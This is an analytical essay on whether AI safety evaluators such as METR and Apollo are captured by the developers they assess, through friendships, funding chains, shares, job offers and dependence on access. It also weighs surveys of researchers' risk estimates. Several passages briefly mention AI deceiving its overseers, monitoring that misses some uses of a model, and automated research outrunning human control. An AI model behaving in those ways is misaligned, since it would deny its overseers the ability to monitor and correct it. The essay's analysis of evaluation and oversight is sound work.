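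Transformer also reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from developers, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It suggests that almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, co-workers or lovers in their own office or at a developer. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its writers know the community well and had little reason to make it look bad, but they give no count to support this impression.

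Bak-Coleman has mapped the links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism, and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman concludes that staff move freely between companies, charities and evaluators, but acknowledges that the map is not exhaustive and that AI did much of the work of compiling it.

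The map is a useful list of ties, but it can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everyone who has none. If ten of an evaluator's employees used to work for developers, the map would show the same ten links whether they were most of a staff of 12 or 5% of a staff of 200. A proper study of career moves would start with complete staff lists and follow everyone who left, including those who left the field.

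It would also record the direction of each move. Someone who goes from a developer to an evaluator may bring the company's outlook with them, as Kwak thought former bankers did, while someone who goes from an evaluator to a developer may have been hoping for that job while still an evaluator. Moves from government to developers are easy to find but hard to generalise from. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, was to lead a new policy team at OpenAI. Ball is a policy scholar, not a safety researcher, and Axios describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government.

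Much of the closeness comes from people hiring those they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. If many small organisations hire like this, the same people will keep turning up at different organisations, even if no developer planned it.

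Public disclosures will miss many of the relationships that matter to Kwak's theory. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters from covering a company that employs their spouse and requires the publication to disclose the conflict, but it explicitly excludes friendships. Under METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down a potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A close friendship could fail that test, but the staff applying it belong to the same small community and may think such friendships are too normal for an outsider to worry about.

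A reader who replied to Transformer's article thought it exaggerated the field's isolation. The reader pointed out that most researchers from MATS, a large training programme, publish at mainstream conferences. They also mentioned close collaboration between the people behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast of rapid and dangerous progress, and the people behind AI as Normal Technology, who expect AI to develop more like earlier inventions. These are good examples of contact with academics and intellectual opponents, but they don't show that safety researchers are distant from developers, because people can have friends in all of these groups.

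Kwak was concerned that bank regulators met bankers constantly but consumer advocates rarely. The equivalent question for safety researchers is whether they keep many friends outside the field whose good opinion matters to them. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* announces a research project on how deeper involvement in AI safety affects people's relationships with family, friends, partners and former colleagues. If those relationships tend to weaken, the approval of people inside the field will matter more to researchers.

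### How people described the pressures when they joined or left

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he expected the company to influence him. He predicted that an AI company would be a "maybe-echo-chamber-y" environment and observed that people are easily influenced by those around them. He also worried that having so many safety researchers at Anthropic could lead to groupthink, bad status dynamics and reluctance to criticise the company.

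The formal limits on his writing were fairly light. He needed Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and could publish on other subjects as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself. He planned to keep the communications staff informally updated about his other writing on AI. He acknowledged that social pressure might still distort what he published, and said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted.

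Carlsmith took some comfort from having published his main views before he joined Anthropic, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn that they were right. This position is reasonable. If he comes to think better of Anthropic, though, introspection can't settle whether he has learned something or absorbed the local outlook, because the two could feel the same to him.

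Carlsmith's starting views are on record, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He wrote that he didn't think Anthropic or any other company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction. He also had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic.

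Readers disagreed about Carlsmith's reasoning. One thought his post was a complete argument against working at Anthropic, and that he was "tying himself in knots" to justify taking the job. Another thought he gave the objections less weight than the first reader did. A third recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably distorts judgement more than owning shares does.

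The Anthropic employee who listed their own biases made a similar comparison, and thought the value of their shares accounted for only a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgement. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is a fair objection and applies to social pressure too. The employee's admission that social pressures exist is more convincing than their estimate of how little the shares matter, because people have an obvious reason to play down a financial motive.

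Brundage described similar pressures when he left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He left partly because he wanted to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure his analysis had been somewhat biased despite his efforts. He also wanted more freedom to publish and more time for research that he thought would have greater impact outside the industry, and he found it hard to say which reason mattered most. He still thought that working at OpenAI was one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do.

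Limits on publication exert pressure through the employer's power rather than through friendship or admiration, so a company can impose them even on researchers who dislike their colleagues. Another former OpenAI employee described its review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said it affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper they may not be able to publish.

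Brundage had a strong sense that it was easier in industry to feel that extremely capable AI was close. He didn't know why, since the models inside the companies weren't far ahead of those the public could use. If people inside and outside the companies had much the same evidence, something about working there may have made it more vivid. People who already expected rapid progress may also have been more likely to take jobs at AI companies.

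When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he said that neither it nor any of its leading competitors was ready for artificial general intelligence, though he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. According to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*, he now directs an institute that promotes outside auditing of the most advanced AI.

Both accounts come from unusually reflective people who chose to write about their decisions. Someone who gradually adopted a company's outlook without noticing would have no reason to publish a similar account, so first-hand accounts are least likely to come from the people most affected by cultural capture.

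### Page Hedley's career

Page Hedley has worked for a developer, a university centre, a research institute, a funder and an outside evaluator. Alexander quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article on the first of these jobs. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept returning to how it could raise more money and win.

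Hedley later became a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he founded a forecasting platform. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. He was AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy from April 2024 to April 2025, according to The Org's *Page Hedley*. He co-founded Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and is now its chief executive.

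Bak-Coleman presents Hedley's career as an example of the revolving door and as typical of supposedly independent evaluators. The criticism has some merit. Hedley has worked for one of the companies that evaluators assess and for a funder that helps to support METR, and the man who hired him at OpenAI now runs Anthropic. If Guidelight assessed Anthropic, Hedley, as Guidelight's chief executive, would be judging a company led by his former boss.

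Hedley's career also contains a good deal of evidence of independence. Only one of these employers was a developer, and he says he spent part of his time there pressing its executives to consider something they didn't find useful. In April 2025 he co-wrote *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from moving control of its technology from a charity to a for-profit company. Fortune counted more than 30 experts behind the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees.

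OpenAI eventually completed a restructuring, after the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The letter's organisers then published Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Hedley doesn't seem to identify with OpenAI's leadership or fear losing its approval.

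But even if Hedley is independent of OpenAI, he may not be independent of every developer. Alexander recounts that the disagreement over Hedley's proposals, and several others like it, turned Amodei against Brockman. Hedley's criticism of OpenAI might therefore go with sympathy for Anthropic. However, Amodei hired him nine years ago, and nothing in Hedley's list of jobs shows that he has ever gone easy on Anthropic. Guidelight's findings would be better evidence, especially if it discovered similar faults at both companies and had to decide how strongly to criticise each.

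## Could money and access explain the influence instead?

Money could make company safety staff lenient even without cultural capture, because their salaries and shares come from the developer whose models they assess. The outside evaluator METR takes no payment from developers, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. It would depend on them for this access even if its staff had no friends at Anthropic.

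Kwak describes a difference that could help separate material influence from cultural influence. An official who favours an industry out of self-interest would accept a better offer from someone else, but one who has absorbed the industry's outlook won't switch sides for money and may not know where the outlook came from. So if pay or access distorts safety researchers' judgements, changing their pay or access should change those judgements fairly quickly. If the distortion is cultural, their judgements would stay much the same.

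### Salaries, shares and silence

Suppose a safety researcher owns $2 million of her employer's shares. She thinks a model needs three more months of testing, but the delay would cut the company's value by 10%, costing her $200,000. Even if she isn't corrupt, cognitive dissonance gives her a motive to find the case for an early release persuasive.

Developers could break this link by paying safety staff only in cash. They could also reduce safety staff's pay, but that would make safety work less attractive than work on more capable models, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money. Replacing shares with cash of equal value avoids that problem, although people who expect a company to grow quickly will prefer the shares.

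Anthropic's planned stock market listing will make the incentive more visible. Fortune reported that the company filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only occasionally, but employees of a listed one can see within hours how much money a bad safety report has cost them. A listing also creates some pressure to disclose serious risks, because investors can sue a company that hid them.

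OpenAI directly used equity to discourage criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal its existence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the terms embarrassed him and the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Some people had been willing to give up their shares rather than sign.

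A rule like this can keep people quiet without changing what they think. To anyone studying capture, a former employee who is afraid to criticise OpenAI looks the same as one who is content with it, so silence from people who left before mid-2024 is poor evidence that they shared the company's outlook.

### Grants from people who own stakes in developers

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. Critics object instead to some donors' investments. Gyges traces one chain of funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation where METR began. It later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married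 to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits there is no proof.

METR's own list of supporters is inconclusive. It doesn't name Coefficient or RAND, but it includes "many others" and gives no amounts. The amounts matter because an evaluator can afford to lose a donor that provides 5% of its budget, but not one that provides 60%.

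On Bak-Coleman's map, billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that set up evaluators. Bak-Coleman thinks such chains are typical of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, with a few exceptions such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Bak-Coleman argues that having a charity between the investor and the evaluator doesn't make the evaluator independent, and asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

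Most people would be suspicious, and Bak-Coleman is right that an evaluator needs the public's trust as well as actual independence. But a map of who funds whom is incomplete evidence of influence. A charity has its own staff and board, so an investor can't simply order it to punish an evaluator for a harsh report. The investor's stake would make METR lenient only if METR's staff believed that harshness could cost them a grant, and the map can't show whether they believe that.

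Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles. This is a real sacrifice, and they no longer stand to get richer if the developer does well. But if the charity keeps the shares, its budget still depends on the developer's value. If it holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and a damaging report lowers the price by 5%, it has $50 million less to give away, including to evaluators. Selling the shares would end that conflict of interest.

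Donors' investments have also caused trouble for the United Nations. In September 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's supposedly independent AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

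The UN's acknowledgement doesn't establish that donors changed any of the panel's findings. A panel is easier to check for donor influence than a single evaluator if some members have ties to the donors and others don't, because researchers could compare what the two groups wrote about the same draft. If the members with ties were consistently gentler on OpenAI and Anthropic than on other developers, and the other members weren't, the donors' money would be a credible explanation.

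### Past and future jobs

A developer can also reward evaluators by hiring them. METR has reduced the temptation to leave for a developer by offering base salaries that its recruitment page describes as competitive with those at top AI labs. But METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than the salary.

Someone who worked on METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, which Bak-Coleman found in the disclosures METR published with the assessment. The relevant question in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence, is whether staff also work for the company under evaluation or its direct competitors, so METR could truthfully answer no. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks anyway. Patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them, which makes a possible job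 offer one of the better-documented reasons to worry about an assessor's judgement. But an examiner largely decides alone, while METR's other staff could correct a colleague who went easy on Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for ignoring recent jobs. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's job at OpenAI. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and the Forum could adopt the same rule by adding a sentence. Past jobs are probably less worrying than future ones, given that SEC lawyers who came from private practice were no more lenient than their colleagues.

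Another of Bak-Coleman's examples involves a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The companies' announcements confirm both facts but don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic did have some influence, it would presumably want Goodfire to be hard on OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't capture by OpenAI. American heart associations face the same problem when they write medical guidelines. They let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

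### Dependence on access

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve for evaluators who work in a developer's offices, and according to EconoTimes, Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and workspace.

Developers also give METR free tokens, the units of text they charge for when people use their models. Gyges thinks METR could resell them for many millions of dollars but is sure it never would. Tokens for testing the developer's own model are hardly a reward, since METR couldn't do the test without them. But METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, and those are closer to a grant.

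Anthropic's control over information matters more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

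Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence that it studied alongside the company's staff. Kwak expects people to rely more on identity, status and relationships under this kind of uncertainty. Material dependence on a developer can therefore make cultural influence more likely, which makes the two difficult to separate.

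METR has continued to criticize Anthropic as its access to the company has grown. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its survey of employees because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In November, with much closer access, METR still disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. This counts against the idea that access stops evaluators from criticizing developers. However, METR also agreed with Anthropic in November that catastrophic risks were low, which is probably the conclusion a developer cares about most. The models and the evidence had also changed between the reviews.

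Evaluators accept this dependence because they can miss a great deal when working from outside. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, all of which can make their work less rigorous.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time, and some of the most severe risks could arise during that period. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, says that final-version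 testing couldn't have caught a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if developers accept this argument. The argument is still strong, because an evaluator with no ties to a company is of little use if it can't examine the stages and procedures where risks arise.

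Kwak similarly concedes that close relationships can help bank regulators obtain useful information, and doubts that removing the human element from those relationships would be feasible or desirable.

Apollo Research and METR could be usefully compared, because they have opposite policies on payment. Apollo generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation. If payment were the main source of leniency, Apollo should be gentler than METR when both examine the same developer. Both may soon examine OpenAI, since both have signed agreements with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements, which OpenAI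 made with four assessors in November, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI was able to offer less than Altman had pledged because the evaluators had no legal right to more.

### Remedies for money and access

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, deals mainly with money and access. It says developers shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. It also says developers should give evaluators the access of highly privileged employees and let them speak directly to the board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property. Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions,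 and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.

Several signatories run organisations that could win this work. But Miranda Bogen, who has criticised the social entanglement between evaluators and developers' employees, also supports the letter. The letter asks developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let evaluators reveal where they disagree, which could help counter a shared outlook. It proposes little else to counter cultural capture, and closer contact with a developer's staff could make capture more likely. Its biggest weakness on access is that developers can ignore it.

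Legally binding rules solve that problem for the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations permanently at American nuclear plants. Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from this system. Federal regulations require plant owners to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The commission also bars inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in certain nuclear companies.

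Nearly all the commission's budget comes from fees on the companies it regulates, but a plant owner can't withhold the fee after a harsh report or hire a friendlier inspector. Industry money therefore doesn't have to make an inspector dependent on the company. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as another model. The first of these began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, provided they had no say over which evaluator examined which company.

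The nuclear rules also address relationships. The commission has long limited an inspector's time at one plant, usually to seven years. AI evaluators would find this harder to copy. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, so the six people at Anthropic are already about a sixth of the organisation.

But legal power wouldn't remove every pressure. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Examiners at the New York Fed had a legal right to answers, but one still worried about seeming too critical of Goldman Sachs.

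### Remedies for social influence

Kwak first suggests tightening restrictions on the revolving door, for example by making former regulators wait longer before they can lobby their old agencies. This mostly addresses material capture, but it could also weaken the identification between people who would otherwise keep moving between agencies and industry. If AI evaluators had to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, a favourable report would be less useful for getting a job there. The wait would not affect friendships they already had, and a long ban might drive away the few people with the right expertise.

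Rival public-interest groups could help offset the influence of friendships between evaluators and developers. In one version Kwak discusses, an outside group gets full access to the regulatory process and legal standing to act against violations. Groups would compete for this role, which would limit the risk of the industry capturing the outside group too. In AI, a consumer organisation or a trade union might attend when an evaluator and a developer discuss a draft. The evaluator would then meet people who expected toughness as regularly as people who hoped for approval. These groups might lack the expertise to follow the discussion, so they would need money for technical staff, which shouldn't come from donors with stakes in developers.

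Outside review is better at correcting for a shared outlook than for a shortage of information. Kwak recommends reviewers with different loyalties and social networks, although he warns that academics can be captured too. Reviewers of METR's November assessment would be of limited use if they saw only the public version, which omits most of the best evidence. A government could let a few of them read the full version under a duty of secrecy.

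Devil's advocates are the cheapest remedy on Kwak's list and the one aimed most directly at unconscious bias. Kwak cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own cases, which eliminated the self-serving bias on both sides and made them more likely to settle. An evaluator could ask a staff member to write the strongest case against a favourable conclusion and publish it with the report. This would be of little use if that person was hoping for a job at the developer, so the evaluator would need the employment rules as well.

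Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The audits will increase outside scrutiny, but companies that choose and pay their own auditors can reward lenient ones. The companies also have to find auditors quickly in a field where many of the qualified people already know their staff. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

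## Could the shared views come from common origins or from the evidence?

Safety researchers and AI developers could agree about AI risk because they share the same evidence, or because the developers' founders came from the same circles as the researchers. If developers' influence never shaped the researchers' conclusions, better rules on pay, access and friendship would change few of those conclusions. Alexander argued forcefully for this kind of convergence in October 2026, in the essay that recounts Amodei's early years at OpenAI.

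The essay answers critics who think developers warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. Some suspect the warnings are hype, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from plagiarism and water use, or that it helps persuade governments to trust only a few well-connected companies with AI. Alexander calls all these stories clearly false. He argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

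The claim about stupidity is the weakest, because companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies. Scaring the public can backfire, since a company that says its product might end humanity gives campaigners for a ban their best argument. But the strategy might not be foolish if the resulting rules fell hardest on smaller rivals. Stigler expected industries to use regulation in that way.

### Are outside experts as worried?

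Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

The research group AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, had asked similar questions in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report predictions from 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Roughly one in seven of those invited took part, since about 20,000 had received invitations, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One version of the extinction question went to 1,321 of the participants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%,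 which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question got similar answers, though the median for one of them was 10%. Alexander doesn't say which version produced his figure, so the higher number for 2024 could reflect growing concern or just different wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried the field is. Self-selection can have a large effect on such answers. At a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question, asked before the event, was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts replies that it asked everyone who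 completed the survey about such outcomes in two different ways. That is a good answer to complaints about the wording of a single question, but it doesn't make up for the missing views of people who refused to take part.

Another survey from 2024 seems to show the opposite. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Many more named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the result as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

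The two surveys are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction and thinks mass misinformation is nearly certain could easily name misinformation as her main worry. Self-selection may also be a bigger problem in the second survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited.

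Many researchers outside the companies take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, even if few put it first. This refutes the idea that developers invented the worry. Showing that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff would require comparing the two groups, and there are few good comparisons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, but only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI, but their category includes firms of every kind, most of which don't train frontier models.

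The most direct comparison suggests that company staff are more worried than academics about at least one danger, the automation of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading developers, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 considered such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles, and those with minimal concern were largely academics.

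The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through recommendations or professional contacts. Field and colleagues also used Claude, which Anthropic makes, to sort the interviewees' positions into categories for comparison.

The interviewees' explanations for the divide are more useful than the numbers. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. If that explains their concern, their views converged because of evidence that academics saw less vividly. But a company researcher said that leaders encourage discussion of these scenarios, whereas academics fear losing funding if they raise them. A PhD student thought an academic who did so risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Because academics face social pressure too,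 their views can't show what company staff would believe without it.

Alexander incorrectly writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and Alexander describes him quitting in the same paragraph. Hinton's resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but neither he nor the former OpenAI and Anthropic employees Alexander cites can be examples of people who formed their views without ties to the industry.

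Bengio is a better example, and he is not the only one. He co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Hinton, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. Eminent academics evidently take the scenario seriously, although their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

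### What did Amodei think in 2013?

Alexander traces Amodei's concern about superintelligence to a meeting on 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, had come to discuss strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on making superintelligent AI safe. MIRI (2014) describes him and the two other guests as members of the effective altruism community. One of the other guests was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later head of Open Philanthropy.

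The meeting is very strong evidence of a common origin. A future developer and a future funder were arguing about AI safety with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, when none of them had an AI company to protect.

Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is worse evidence for Alexander's claim that company leaders used to give "the exact same warnings", because Amodei spent much of the meeting expressing doubt. Yudkowsky described an AI that is built to produce smiling faces and fills the universe with them, and Amodei found failures of that kind implausible. Amodei also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to be opaque at first. Amodei doubted that using perceptual systems nobody fully understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous, but he readily agreed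 that an error could distort an AI's purpose while it was modifying itself.

Amodei's warnings are far more urgent than they used to be. The change could have come from the evidence, since AI has improved enormously, or from years among colleagues who expected that improvement. Either way, the change doesn't fit capture well, because capture would normally make someone less worried about an industry's product.

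A common origin makes the agreement weaker evidence that the danger is real. Ten people who study a question separately and reach the same answer support it more strongly than ten who took it from the same few books and friends. Alexander's history is evidence against the charge that developers gave safety researchers their beliefs, but both groups could still have inherited the same mistake.

### Does sharing the worry settle what to do?

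Cultural capture doesn't require anyone to lie. Kwak thought many of the regulators who deferred to banks were sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that this is not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press. If Coxon is right, the theory that these warnings are hype is wrong, but sincere belief doesn't rule out cultural capture.

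Alexander's argument is also about why people believe AI is dangerous, but a developer has more at stake in what they want to do about it. People who are equally afraid of AI disagree about whether a safety-minded company should build the most capable models and whether governments should rely on voluntary commitments or set binding limits.

Suppose two researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if only careless companies build advanced AI. They agree that a careful company at the frontier would cut this by five percentage points through better safety work. One thinks the extra competition would add two points, for a total of 17%, and applies for a job there. The other thinks it would add ten, for a total of 25%, and wants the company to stop. They disagree about how much risk the competition adds, which nobody can measure, and Kwak expected social influence to matter most under that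 kind of uncertainty. A developer's friends could come to favour the lower estimate without becoming any less afraid of AI.

In the 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be brought to cooperate. He later co-founded Anthropic, which competes at the frontier of AI development. His fear of a race came before Anthropic, but we can't tell from this where the case for joining one came from.

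In some recent statements, people with similar fears have asked for different things. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, warns that automated research could push AI beyond our ability to understand or control it. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but they did not ask for a limit now or promise to slow down themselves.

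Outsiders have gone further. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) expresses alarm about the same prospect, AI that can build better AI, but blames a developer for pursuing it. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

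Capture would predict that insiders ask for the option to slow down while outsiders ask for an actual slowdown, as they do here. But the employees' statement had to be acceptable to over a thousand signatories across rival companies, so many of them may privately want more than it requests. John Schulman, for example, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

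The interviews by Field and colleagues also show no clear split between company and nonprofit researchers over remedies. Participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A company researcher worried that a ban might do harm by blocking future progress, as a critic of the industry might expect. But a forecaster at a nonprofit also doubted red lines, arguing that more concrete ones track the real danger less closely. Another nonprofit researcher preferred mandatory reporting. Doubts about binding limits are therefore not good evidence of capture on their own.

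### Did safety researchers shape the developers instead?

Some people in effective altruism think the influence ran the other way. In a forum discussion that Akash started about an earlier Alexander essay, one commenter wrote that the leaders in the race to build general AI were all "AI Safety companies" and that the safety community had created the race. Another commenter thought that effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties" to the industry.

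The shared views could well come from common origins. Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and people worried about AI risk have worked at both companies. If an evaluator and Anthropic now use the same concepts, Anthropic may have got them from the evaluator's community. A critic can't tell from the resemblance alone which side influenced the other.

But it goes too far to say that safety researchers created the race. In the 2013 meeting, Amodei already thought Google would probably build a visual system as good as the human brain's within 10 or 20 years. Companies with large research budgets and obvious commercial motives would have pursued powerful AI without help from effective altruists. At most, safety researchers made the race start sooner or gave it more competitors.

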